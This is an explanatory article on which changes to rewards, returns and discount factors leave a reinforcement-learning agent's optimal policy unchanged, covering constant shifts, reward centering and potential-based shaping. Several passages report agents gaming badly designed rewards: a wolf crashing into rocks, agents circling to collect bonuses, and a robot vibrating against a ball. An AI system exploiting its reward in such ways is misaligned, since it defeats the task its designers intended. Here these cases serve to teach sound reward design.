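# Which changes to rewards and returns leave an agent's optimal policy unchanged

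## What does it mean for a change of reward to preserve the optimal policy?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward defines the task. It might be points in a video game, or +1 for each part that a robot fits correctly. In practice, engineers seldom train the agent on exactly that reward. They rescale it so that the same learning parameters work for many tasks, clip extreme values, add bonuses for progress towards a distant goal, or give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. Each of these changes alters the quantity that the agent maximises. Some provably leave the best behaviour unchanged, some do so only under conditions that are easy to miss, and some amount to setting a different task. To tell them apart, we need exact definitions of "best behaviour"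 and of what it means for a change to preserve it.

### The basic definitions

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP:

M = (S, A, P, μ₀, R, γ)

Here S is the set of states the agent can be in and A is the set of actions. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and μ₀ is the distribution of starting states. R is the reward function and γ (gamma) is the discount factor. "Markov" means that the current state contains all the information about the past that is relevant to the future. A single frame of a video game is usually not Markov, because it shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving.

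A policy is a rule for choosing actions:

π(a | s) = the probability that the agent takes action a in state s

At step t the agent is in state sₜ, takes action aₜ, lands in state sₜ₊₁ and receives the reward

rₜ = R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

A reward rates one step only, and a step that pays nothing may open the way to one that pays a great deal. What the agent maximises is therefore the return, the sum of rewards over time:

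G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 ten steps away adds about 35 to the return. At γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards, which is finite in a game that ends. In a task that runs forever, the sum may be infinite, so γ has to be below 1. One formula can cover both cases, because an episode that ends is equivalent to one that enters a terminal state, never leaves it, and earns zero reward from then on (Farahmand, 2025, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*).

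Chance in the environment or in the policy makes the return random, so comparisons use its average, or expected value, E. The action value of a in state s is the expected return from taking that action first and following π afterwards:

Qπ(s, a) = E[G | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, then π]

Averaging over starting states as well gives one number for the whole policy, J(π) = E[G | π]. An optimal policy π⋆ is one that no other policy beats:

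J(π⋆) ≥ J(π) for every policy π

Farahmand's slightly stronger definition requires π⋆ to be at least as good as any other policy from every state, not just on average over the starting states. The two definitions differ only for states that the policy never reaches.

A task can have many optimal policies, so "the optimal policy" is often shorthand for a set. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only actions that maximise Q⋆, the action values under optimal play. Where two actions tie, the agent may take either one or choose between them at random, and each way of breaking the tie gives another optimal policy.

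### Four places where a change can act

An engineer who wants to compress large numbers with an increasing function f, such as the square root, needs to specify what f applies to, for example each reward or the whole return.

A change f can be applied to each reward before the rewards are summed. The agent then maximises the expected value of f(r₀) + γf(r₁) + γ²f(r₂) + …. Reward clipping, which limits every reward to a range such as −1 to +1, works this way, as does any bonus that the engineer adds to the reward at each step.

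It may go on the whole return. The rewards accumulate as before, only the total passes through f, and the agent maximises E[f(G)].

A less visible place is inside the learning algorithm. Many algorithms keep a table or a neural network of estimated action values and move each estimate a little towards a target. In Q-learning, the classic algorithm of this family, the target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

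rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a)

An engineer can leave the rewards alone and store the estimates on a compressed scale. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a logarithm. Their basic update expands the stored value of the next state back to the ordinary scale, adds the reward there, and compresses the result again. With Q̃ for the stored, compressed values, the target becomes

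f(rₜ + γ maxₐ f⁻¹(Q̃(sₜ₊₁, a)))

Finally, we can change the discount factor or the horizon, which is the number of steps over which rewards count. This changes the weight of each reward in the sum but not the reward itself.

Where f is applied matters because f does not generally commute with adding or averaging. For example, if f is the square root and an episode has rewards of 9 and 16, transforming each reward gives a total of 3 + 4 = 7, while transforming the total gives √25 = 5. Similarly, if a return is 0 or 100 with equal probability, the average of the square roots is 5, but the square root of the average is a little over 7. So a function proven to preserve the optimal policy when applied in one place may not preserve it when applied in another.

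### How much survives

The weakest requirement is that some policy that was optimal before the change is still optimal after it. Replacing every reward with zero meets this requirement, because all policies then tie, but it also makes the worst policy optimal. For someone who only wants a good final agent, the condition to check is that every policy optimal after the change was also optimal before it. This condition allows some policies to stop being optimal. If two routes were worth 5 each and the change makes them worth 5 and 4, only one is still optimal, but an agent that takes it is following a policy that was optimal under the original rewards.

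A stronger requirement is that the set of optimal policies stay exactly the same. Researchers usually mean this when they call two rewards equivalent, as Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) do in *Calculus on MDPs*.

An even stronger requirement is to preserve the ranking of all policies by expected return, including ties. Skalse and Abate distinguish this from the previous requirement. Preserving the ranking also preserves the optimal policies, but two rewards can share their optimal policies and still rank other policies differently.

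A change of reward can preserve the optimal policy but alter the ranking of other policies. For example, a task might have three routes worth 10, 6 and 0, which a change of reward makes worth 10, 4 and 0. The order of the three routes stays the same, so the best route is still the best. But a policy that tosses a coin to choose between the best and worst routes is worth 5 on average in both versions, which is less than the middle route before the change and more than the middle route after it. Preserving the ranking of all policies therefore constrains the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order, and far fewer changes preserve that ranking than preserve the optimal policy.

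Whether a change of reward needs to preserve the entire order of policies depends on how well the agent learns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that practical learning algorithms often aren't guaranteed to find a globally optimal policy, and suggest that it may therefore be prudent to preserve the entire order. In the three-route task, the change preserves the optimal policy, but an agent that had to choose between the middle route and the coin toss would now pick the coin toss and lose a point under the original reward.

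A claim of preservation also needs a scope, since it may hold for one reward in one environment or for every reward in every environment. Jenner and colleagues call a term added to the reward optimality-preserving only if it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged for any original reward, in any environment consistent with what is known about the possible transitions. Their theorem covers discounted, never-ending tasks with bounded rewards, where for any two possible next states the agent could have separate actions leading to each. They prove that in this setting such a term must contribute the same discounted total along every path from a given starting state. It therefore shifts the expected return of all policies by the same amount, which preserves their full ranking as well as the optimal set. If an added term keeps the optimal policies but reorders the others, it does so only for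 some rewards or environments and changes the optimal set for others.

### The training objective and the evaluation score

All of this compares two quantities, and it helps to give them fixed names. The training objective is what the learning algorithm actually maximises, after every transformation. The evaluation score is what people judge the finished agent by. Van Seijen and colleagues call them the learning metric and the performance metric, and they define a task as an MDP together with a performance metric, so that the yardstick is part of the problem. In their experiments the two are, unless they say otherwise,

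training objective = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], without end

evaluation score = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + rₕ₋₁], over a fixed horizon of h steps

The best policy for the first may not be the best for the second, and the metric gap is the score lost as a result. The two can also differ in value but have the same optimal policy. For example, one test task in the same paper is a chain of 50 states in which always choosing "left" is best under every discount factor and horizon.

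The best-documented mismatch between training and evaluation is in Atari games. Researchers have long tested agents on the Arcade Learning Environment, an interface to an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. Most of the algorithms discount rewards. Clipping rewards has also been common since the 2015 Deep Q-Network, the agent that made the benchmark famous, and it makes a reward of 1000 equal to a reward of 1. Papers then report the average undiscounted game score, which *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) calls "a different objective than what most RL agents are optimizing for". Castro does not treat this as simply a mistake, because a policy is optimal only relative to a discount factor. Comparing the optimal policies of agents trained with different discount factors therefore requires a common score, and the undiscounted score provides one.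 Castro recommends that papers state the training and evaluation discounts separately.

A mismatch of this kind produces no error message, and the Q-learning update shows why:

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + α[rₜ + γ maxₐ Q(sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)]

The step size α sets how far each estimate moves. The reward rₜ is just a number, and the formula doesn't distinguish the game's own points from a clipped version of them or an added bonus. Farahmand treats the reward as part of the problem specification, separate from the method for solving the problem. Under suitable conditions, the algorithm converges to the optimal action values for whichever reward it receives. An agent with an unsuitable reward can therefore learn correctly. Its estimates settle, its training return rises, and its code works as intended. The loss shows up only in the evaluation score, where it looks like ordinary weak learning unless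 someone knows what the best possible policy would have scored. Usually nobody knows that for a large game, but anyone can work it out by hand for a small enough one.

### The two-route game

The running example is a game in which the agent makes a single decision, choosing route A or route B at the start. Route A is short and gives a reward at every step. Route B is longer and gives a reward only at the end, and it comes in two versions, one certain and one a gamble.

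| Route | Steps | Rewards in order | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 |
| B, version B1 | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 40 | 40 |
| B, version B2 | 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0, then 200 with probability 1/5, otherwise 0 | 40 |

Choosing the route counts as the first step, so route A gives a reward at t = 0, 1 and 2, and route B gives one only at t = 4. In version B2, the last step leads to one of two endings, and the reward depends on which one the agent reaches.

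The evaluation score is the expected undiscounted total reward. In both versions, the action values at the start are 30 for A and 40 for B. An agent that picks B with probability p scores 30 + 10p on average, so the only optimal policy is to always pick B. B1 and B2 have the same score and timing, but their final rewards differ in size and in whether they are certain. If a change of reward affects B1 and B2 differently, it must be because of one or both of those differences.

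An example with two routes can't show every way a change can affect the ranking of policies. If the training objective is an average over the routes taken, the ranking depends only on which route is worth more. A change can therefore keep B ahead and preserve the whole ranking, make the routes tie so that every policy is optimal, or put A ahead and reverse the ranking. Showing a change that affects only part of the ranking, as in the coin toss example above, requires a third route. Later sections recalculate the choice between A and B under each change to the rewards, the return, the value targets and the discount factor, and compare the result with the original scores of 30 and 40.

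## When is it safe to multiply rewards or add a constant to them?

The simplest changes to a reward function are to multiply every reward by the same number m and to add the same number c to every reward. Engineers often do both at once, for example to bring rewards into the range −1 to +1. If m is positive, the combination r′ = mr + c is a positive affine transformation. Multiplying by a positive m is safe in every task, but adding c is safe only if the agent can't influence how long an episode lasts.

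### Multiplying every reward

After the multiplication, the return of any episode is

G′ = mr₀ + γmr₁ + γ²mr₂ + … = mG

Averages scale in the same way, so for every policy π

J′(π) = E[mG | π] = mJ(π)

Multiplying every reward by a positive m preserves the ranking of all policies, including ties, so the optimal policies stay the same. This holds for any environment, discount factor or episode length. In the two-route game, dividing every reward by 10 makes route A worth 3 and both versions of route B worth 4.

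With m = 0, all policies tie, and a negative m reverses their ranking. Multiplying by −1 makes the routes worth −30 and −40, so the agent takes A. A programmer makes this mistake by passing a cost function to an algorithm that maximises reward, and a more effective algorithm then produces worse behaviour.

The multiplier has to be the same for every reward. Doubling only route A's rewards would raise its return from 30 to 60 and make it better than route B, which returns 40. The multiplier also has to apply to the whole training objective, including any entropy bonus for random behaviour or KL penalty for departing from a reference policy. A positive multiplier doesn't change the optimal policy, but it does change the size of the gradients a neural network learns from.

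### Adding a constant

In a task that never ends, adding c to every reward gives

G′ = G + c + γc + γ²c + … = G + c/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to each reward raises the value of every policy by 100, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The ranking also stays the same if we judge policies by their average reward per step, because adding a constant c to each reward raises every average by c.

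In an episode of T steps, the agent collects the constant only T times:

G′ = G + c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting, this is G + cT. The length T can depend on what the agent does, so policies gain different amounts. Writing L(π) for the expected discounted length of an episode under policy π, we get

J′(π) = J(π) + cL(π)

Adding a positive constant to every reward favours policies that prolong the episode, and adding a negative one favours policies that end it quickly, whether by success or failure. If one policy's expected return is Δ higher than another's before a constant c is added, it stays higher only if Δ + c(L₁ − L₂) is positive, where L₁ and L₂ are the expected episode lengths under the first and second policies. The constant doesn't change which policy is optimal when the expected length is the same for all policies, as when every episode has a fixed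 number of steps or ends through a random event outside the agent's control.

Adding a constant to every reward makes no difference in a continuing task, as a standard textbook exercise asks students to prove, but it can change the optimal policy in an episodic task such as running a maze. Suppose a robot receives +1 for escaping and 0 on every other step, without discounting. Every policy that is certain to escape has a return of 1, so a slow escape is as good as a fast one. After adding −1 to every reward, an escape in T steps has a return of 1 − T, and only the fastest is optimal. After adding +1, the return is 1 + T, and the robot does better the longer it stays inside. A designer who wants a quick escape should therefore include the −1 in the definition of the task. The University of Waterloo's *Lecture 18 on Markov Decision Process 1* makes a similar point with a small grid world, giving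 its optimal policies under five headings that range from life being "quite unpleasant" to life being "good".

In the two-route game, the constant counts three times for A and five times for B:

| Constant c | Route A: 30 + 3c | Route B: 40 + 5c | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 60 | 90 | B |
| 0 | 30 | 40 | B |
| −5 | 15 | 15 | Tie |
| −6 | 12 | 10 | A |
| −20 | −30 | −60 | A |

The optimal choice changes from B to A when c is below −5. An agent trained with c = −6 correctly learns to take A, and scores 30 instead of 40 in evaluation. B1 and B2 give the same results, because the constant's effect depends only on the length of the route. No positive constant can change the optimal choice in this game, since the better route is also the longer one. If B were worth only 25, any constant above 2.5 would make the agent wrongly choose B.

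### The condition behind "affine transformations are safe"

Researchers often cite the two results together as the rule that affine transformations of the reward don't change the optimal policy. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, state it as a lemma to justify normalising the rewards of simulated robot arms. Their proof for the added constant sums c over infinitely many steps, which gives c/(1 − γ). They then check the result in the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the reward and the value of the next state. The check succeeds because

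c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ)

In other words, the next state gains as much value as the current one. This fails at a terminal state, whose value is zero before and after the change. The last step of an episode therefore gains only c, the step before it gains c + γc, and so on back to the start. The lemma omits this condition, although Puranic and colleagues train their robots in episodes. The conclusion still holds if all episodes of a task run for the same number of steps, but it may not hold if reaching the goal ends the episode.

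The exception is easy to miss. Code that adds c to "every reward" adds it to the steps the agent takes, but not to the endless zeros that formally follow in the terminal state. Seen this way, the change isn't a constant shift at all, because it raises the reward of being alive relative to the reward of having finished. (Shaping with a constant potential also produces a constant shift, and needs the same care at the end of an episode.)

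Ordinary normalisation can change which policy is optimal. The rewards in version B1 of the two-route game lie between 0 and 40. An engineer could map them onto the range −1 to +1 by dividing by 20 and subtracting 1. Route A then gives −0.5 three times, a total of −1.5, while route B gives −1 four times and +1 once, a total of −3, so the optimal route changes from B to A. Dividing by 40 instead maps the rewards onto the range 0 to 1 without adding a constant, and B remains optimal with a total of 1, compared with 0.75 for A.

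### Agents that died early or stalled

*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a game in which a wolf was supposed to catch sheep. The wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 for each second of delay. After many rounds of training, it learned to run into a rock and die. Hitting a rock immediately lost it as many points as ten seconds of failed chasing, so a wolf that couldn't yet catch anything lost fewer points by dying early. Without the time penalty, a failed chase would have lost no points, and the wolf would have had no reason to hit the rock.

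But early death was probably not the optimal policy, because a wolf skilled enough to catch one sheep in 20 seconds would finish with 8 points. Even when skilled hunting scores highest, the penalty can make suicide score higher than clumsy hunting, which is a beginner's only other option.

A positive reward per step has the opposite effect. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had a language model write extra rewards for DoorKey-8×8, a grid world in which the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of the generated functions gave +0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high total reward but completing the task only about 5% of the time. With hand-written rewards, agents in the same environment succeeded every time. The bonus created the same incentive to keep the episode going as a constant would,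 although it was not strictly constant, because turning on the spot earned nothing. The bonus explains the circling, but it isn't the only reason for the low success rate, since agents without any extra reward succeeded in only 2.3% of episodes.

### Survival bonuses in imitation learning

This problem can arise without anyone deliberately adding a constant. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (*Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, 2018) found it in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a given reward. A classifier called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward for a step increases with D.

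One common formula for this reward is −log(1 − D), which is never negative, so it acts as a survival bonus whatever the expert did. Another is log D, which is never positive, so it penalises every step. A third, log D − log(1 − D), can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's steps from the expert's, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode early.

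Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the survival bonus with a task of three states. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A dawdling agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. For a discriminator trained to tell these two apart, D is 1/2 for the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, which the expert never takes. With natural logarithms, −log(1 − D) gives rewards of about 0.69, 1.10 and 0. At γ = 0.99 the returns are

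expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 ≈ 1.78

dawdler: 0.69 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.69 + 0.99³ × 1.10 ≈ 2.44

The step back gives no reward, but it lets the agent collect the 0.69 again. With these rewards, going straight to the goal is better only if γ is below about 0.73, far lower than the values engineers normally use.

Their experiment with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, comes close to a pure test of the added constant. They fixed an untrained discriminator at D = 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward, about 0.69, at every step. This reward would make all policies equal in a task that never ended, but a Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so the agent earned more by staying upright. It reached about a third of the expert's score without using any demonstrations, and outperformed behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's actions. A good score from an imitation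 algorithm can therefore come from the sign of its reward rather than from anything it learned about the expert.

The same bias also caused failures on tasks where speed mattered. Kostrikov and colleagues had a simulated Kuka robot arm reach for a block in as few frames as possible, or push one block next to another. With the always-positive reward and 600 human demonstrations, the agent completely failed to recover the expert's behaviour.

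Their repair is to give the state after the end of an episode, which they call the absorbing state, a reward of its own. They add an indicator to the state that marks it as absorbing, and the discriminator learns a reward for it from the demonstrations and the agent's own episodes. The return from the last step T onwards becomes

r(last step) + γr(absorbing) + γ²r(absorbing) + …

If the expert finishes quickly, the demonstrations contain the absorbing state early, and the discriminator can reward the agent for reaching it. If the expert survives for a long time, the discriminator can instead reward the agent for staying out of that state. The repair also removes the effect of a constant, because every policy now receives it on every step, both before and after the episode ends. For example, a discriminator that always outputs 0.5 gives a reward of 0.69 per step, so every policy has a return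 of 0.69/(1 − γ).

With this change, the agent quickly learned to imitate the human demonstrations on the Kuka tasks. The infinite sum has a simple closed form, γr(absorbing)/(1 − γ), but Kostrikov and colleagues found that using it directly was much less stable. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out another drawback: the method turns a finite-horizon task into an infinite-horizon one and needs extra code around each environment to supply the absorbing states.

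### Reward centering

In a continuing task, engineers can exploit the freedom to add a constant. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, subtract a running estimate of the average reward from every reward. In the simplest version, the estimate r̄ moves a little towards each new reward:

r̄ ← r̄ + β(r − r̄)

The agent then learns from r − r̄, which removes a large constant that all the values share. In the paper's example, a process cycles through three states and receives +3 once per cycle, an average of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, the ordinary values of the states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. Centering subtracts 100 from each, leaving 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01. The differences between states, which determine the choice of action, stay the same, but the learning algorithm no longer has to estimate the shared 100.

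An inaccurate estimate r̄ of the average reward still leaves the optimal policy unchanged, because an error of k shifts every value by the same k/(1 − γ). But the same estimate has to be subtracted for every policy being compared. Subtracting each policy's own average from its rewards would remove most of the difference between a good policy and a bad one. For Q-learning with a table of values, Naik and colleagues prove that a version of centering converges, under standard conditions, to the optimal action values minus a shared constant.

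They also tested a queuing task in which the agent uses the number of free servers to decide whether to accept each incoming job, worth 1, 2, 4 or 8. They added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ordinary Q-learning behaved very differently across the five versions, while Q-learning with centering behaved almost identically. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) later applied centering to several deep learning algorithms on simulated robots and reported average gains in reward per step of between about 9% and 158%, depending on the algorithm.

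Naik and colleagues warn against using centering in episodic tasks. In a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches the goal, centering turns every reward into zero, so wandering becomes as good as taking the shortest path. Centering also changes the better choice in the two-route game from B to A. An agent that always takes A averages 10 points per step, and one that always takes B averages 8, so centering subtracts between 8 and 10 from each reward, which is more than the 5 at which the choice flips. Subtracting 8 makes A worth 6 and B worth 0, and subtracting 10 makes A worth 0 and B worth −10. Route A is the better choice for a player who restarts the game immediately and wants the most points per step, but a player judged on the score of each game loses 10 points by taking it.

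## Why does adding a difference of potentials leave the optimal policy unchanged?

Adding a constant changes the reward at every step by the same amount. Designers more often want to add a bonus for particular steps, such as those that bring the agent closer to a goal it would rarely find by chance. Researchers call this reward shaping. The agent learns from r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the shaping reward. Many natural choices of F change the optimal policy, because the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly without finishing the task. If F is a difference of potentials, the optimal policy stays the same in every environment.

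### Agents that collected the bonus and missed the goal

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It gained reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

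The other standard example is a soccer-playing robot that received a bonus for touching the ball. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) used this example to motivate their theory in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024), the robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly.

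*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), contains a small version of the bicycle problem. Four states lie in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, entering the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose we add 3 to the reward for every move towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so each round trip between neighbouring states gains 1. The agent can always improve its return by making one more round trip before entering the goal, so no policy that reaches the goal is optimal.

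The fix is to subtract 3 from the reward for every move away from the goal. A step back then has a reward of −4, and a round trip totals −2, as it did before shaping. Klassen gets these numbers by assigning the four states the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in value to each reward.

### The telescoping sum

Ng and colleagues generalise this idea. A potential function Φ assigns a number to every state, and the shaping reward for a move from s to s′ is

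F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The designer can choose any bounded Φ, including a very bad one. To see why, take an episode of three steps and write out the shaping rewards with their discounts:

step 0: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

step 1: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

step 2: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The term γΦ(s₁) enters at step 0 with a plus sign and at step 1 with a minus sign. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) one step later. Only the first and last potentials survive, and for an episode of T steps

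G′ = G + γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(s₀)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. In a task that never ends, with γ below 1, the factor γᵀ shrinks to zero as T grows, and the middle term disappears. In a task that ends, the designer has to make it disappear by setting Φ to zero at every terminal state. In both cases

G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions don't determine s₀, so shaping subtracts the same amount from the return of every policy that starts there.

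We can start the count at any state s, with any first action a. Averaging over what follows gives, for every policy π,

Qπ′(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Φ(s)

and in particular

Q⋆′(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action a, so subtracting it shifts the values of all actions in a state by the same amount. If the two actions at the start of the two-route game are worth 30 and 40, a potential of 25 at the start makes them worth 5 and 15. The better action is still better by 10, and actions that tied before still tie. As Klassen points out, a policy that falls 2 points short of the optimum before shaping also falls 2 points short after it. Averaged over starting states, J′(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)], so shaping preserves the full ranking of policies, including which ones are optimal.

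Klassen's slides also derive the result from the Bellman equation, which for optimal action values is

Q⋆(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q⋆(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q⋆(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, so Q⋆ − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. When the task is discounted, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q⋆ − Φ must be the shaped task's optimal action value. This version of the proof matters for Q-learning, which updates one step at a time and never computes the whole sum.

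Ng and colleagues suggest using the optimal value of each state, V⋆(s) = maxₐ Q⋆(s, a), as the potential where it is available. The shaped action values are then zero for the best actions and negative for all others. In the two-route game without discounting, V⋆ is 40 at the start and at every later stage of route B. Along route A it falls to 20 after the first step and 10 after the second. With shaping, choosing A earns 10 + 20 − 40 = −10 and choosing B earns 0 + 40 − 40 = 0, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would correctly choose B. Every later step on either route earns 0, except the last step in version B2, which earns 160 or −40 and averages 0.

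Anyone who knew V⋆ would not need to train an agent, so designers use an estimate. In one of the grid worlds in Klassen's slides, each step gives a reward of −1, and each attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. A reasonable estimate of V⋆ there is minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. A poor estimate can slow learning but doesn't change the optimal policy. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization* that, for a learner that stores its values in a table, shaping has the same effect as starting every estimate higher by Φ(s).

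### Why no other form is safe everywhere

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. For any shaping reward F that isn't a difference of potentials, there are transition probabilities and original rewards r for which the optimal policy under r + F is not optimal under r. Such an F may therefore lead to a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

The undiscounted case shows why. Suppose two paths lead from the same state to the same later state, and F adds d more along one of them. We can build a task in which the agent has to choose between these paths, and set the original rewards so that the path with the smaller bonus is better by d/2. After shaping, the other path is better by d/2, so the agent takes it instead. To rule this out, F must add the same total along every path between the same two states. We can then pick a reference state and define Φ(s) as the total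 that F adds on the way from there to s. F on each transition is the difference in Φ between its two states, so F is a potential-based reward. Jenner and colleagues require the same path independence of an added term.

The converse still allows a bonus that isn't potential-based to preserve the optimal policy in some tasks. Adding 5 to the reward for choosing route A isn't potential-based shaping, because it raises A's total by 5 and leaves B's unchanged, whereas a potential would change both totals by −Φ(start). The routes are then worth 35 and 40, so B is still the right choice. If A had been worth 38 before the bonus, the optimal choice would have switched to A. Rewarding progress on the bicycle would likewise be harmless on a road where it couldn't turn round. Skalse and colleagues extend the theorem by describing all the transformations that preserve the optimal policies of one given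 task, a larger set than those that do so in every task.

### The potential of a terminal state

The proof needs γᵀΦ(last state) to vanish, and in an episodic task this doesn't happen by itself. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two terminal states. From a state with potential 0, the agent can go to g₁, which pays nothing and has a potential of 1000, or to g₂, which pays 100 and has a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are

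g₁: 1000γ

g₂: 100 + 10γ

The agent prefers g₁ whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, which includes almost every discount factor in practical use.

Shaping can reverse the choice in the two-route game too. Let γ be 1, give all of route B and the start a potential of 0, and let the potential along route A rise to 6, then 12, then 15 at the end. Route B is worth 40 throughout. Route A depends on how the designer handles the last step:

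| Treatment of A's last step | Shaped rewards on A | Total for A | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| The end keeps its potential of 15 | 16, 16, 13 | 45 | A |
| No shaping reward on the last step | 16, 16, 10 | 42 | A |
| The end has a potential of 0 | 16, 16, −2 | 30 | B |

Leaving out the last shaping reward, a fix Grześ proposed in an earlier doctoral thesis, fails because the sum then ends one state sooner and still contains the potential of the state before the end, which is 12 in this example. Setting the terminal potential to zero makes the last shaping reward cancel the bonuses the agent collected on the way. The −2 is the genuine reward of 10 minus the 12 points from the two bonuses of 6, rather than a penalty for finishing.

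Ng and colleagues did treat goal states separately. As Grześ explains, their condition concerned the shaping reward for moves out of a goal, and no such moves occur after the episode ends. A designer could meet this condition and still give the goals different potentials, which affect the shaping reward for moves into them.

Formally, an episode can be treated as never ending, with the agent staying in the terminal state forever. If shaping continued there, every further step would add γΦ − Φ = −(1 − γ)Φ. Discounted from step T onwards, these terms sum to −γᵀΦ(last state), which exactly cancels the remainder of γᵀΦ(last state). Training code stops at step T, so the agent never receives them. At γ = 1 each term is zero, so the remainder would stay even if the episode never ended.

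A non-zero terminal potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged if it adds the same amount to every policy's return. In Klassen's row of states, the goal has a potential of 9, and without discounting, every episode that reaches the goal gains 9. With γ below 1, an episode that reaches the goal after T steps would gain 9γᵀ, so faster arrivals would gain more.

The rule also applies to games with several agents. Potential-based shaping preserves their Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. In Grześ's example, two agents together earn 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Mismatching becomes a new equilibrium if the losing end state keeps a large enough potential. Without discounting, any potential above 20 is large enough, since −10 plus the potential exceeds 10.

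### Mismatched discounts and time limits

The γ in the shaping reward has to be the one with which the agent discounts its return. If the shaping reward uses another factor β, the terms no longer cancel in pairs. With zero potential at the end, what remains is

G′ = G − Φ(s₀) + (β − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

When β is larger than γ, the agent gains by spending time in states with high potential. When β is smaller, it gains by avoiding them. Even a perfect potential then gives wrong advice. Suppose the agent in the two-route game doesn't discount, but the shaping reward uses β = 0.9 with the optimal values as potentials. Route A passes through intermediate potentials of 20 and 10, which cost it a tenth of 30. Route B passes through four intermediate states with a potential of 40 each, which cost it a tenth of 160:

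route A: 30 − 40 − 3 = −13

route B: 40 − 40 − 16 = −16

The agent takes route A, as it would for any β below about 0.92. It rejects route B because B's potential stays high for a long time, even though that potential correctly reflects the 40 points still to come.

Time limits cause trouble for a different reason. Training code often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, whatever state the agent is in. Grześ notes that the state at the cut-off then counts as terminal, so its potential has to be zero for that episode. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it. If the designer doesn't set the potential to zero at the cut-off, the remainder is γᵀΦ(last state). At γ = 0.99, this is about 37% of the final potential with a limit of 100 steps, but less than 0.01% with a limit of 1000.

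The last state should keep its ordinary potential, however, if the algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption and adds an estimate of the value the agent would have collected afterwards. In the shaped task, an accurate estimate is V − Φ, which already cancels the remainder by subtracting the last state's potential. Setting that potential to zero as well would subtract it twice.

### A constant shift is shaping with a constant potential

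Suppose Φ has the same value k in every state. Each step then receives

F = γk − k = −(1 − γ)k

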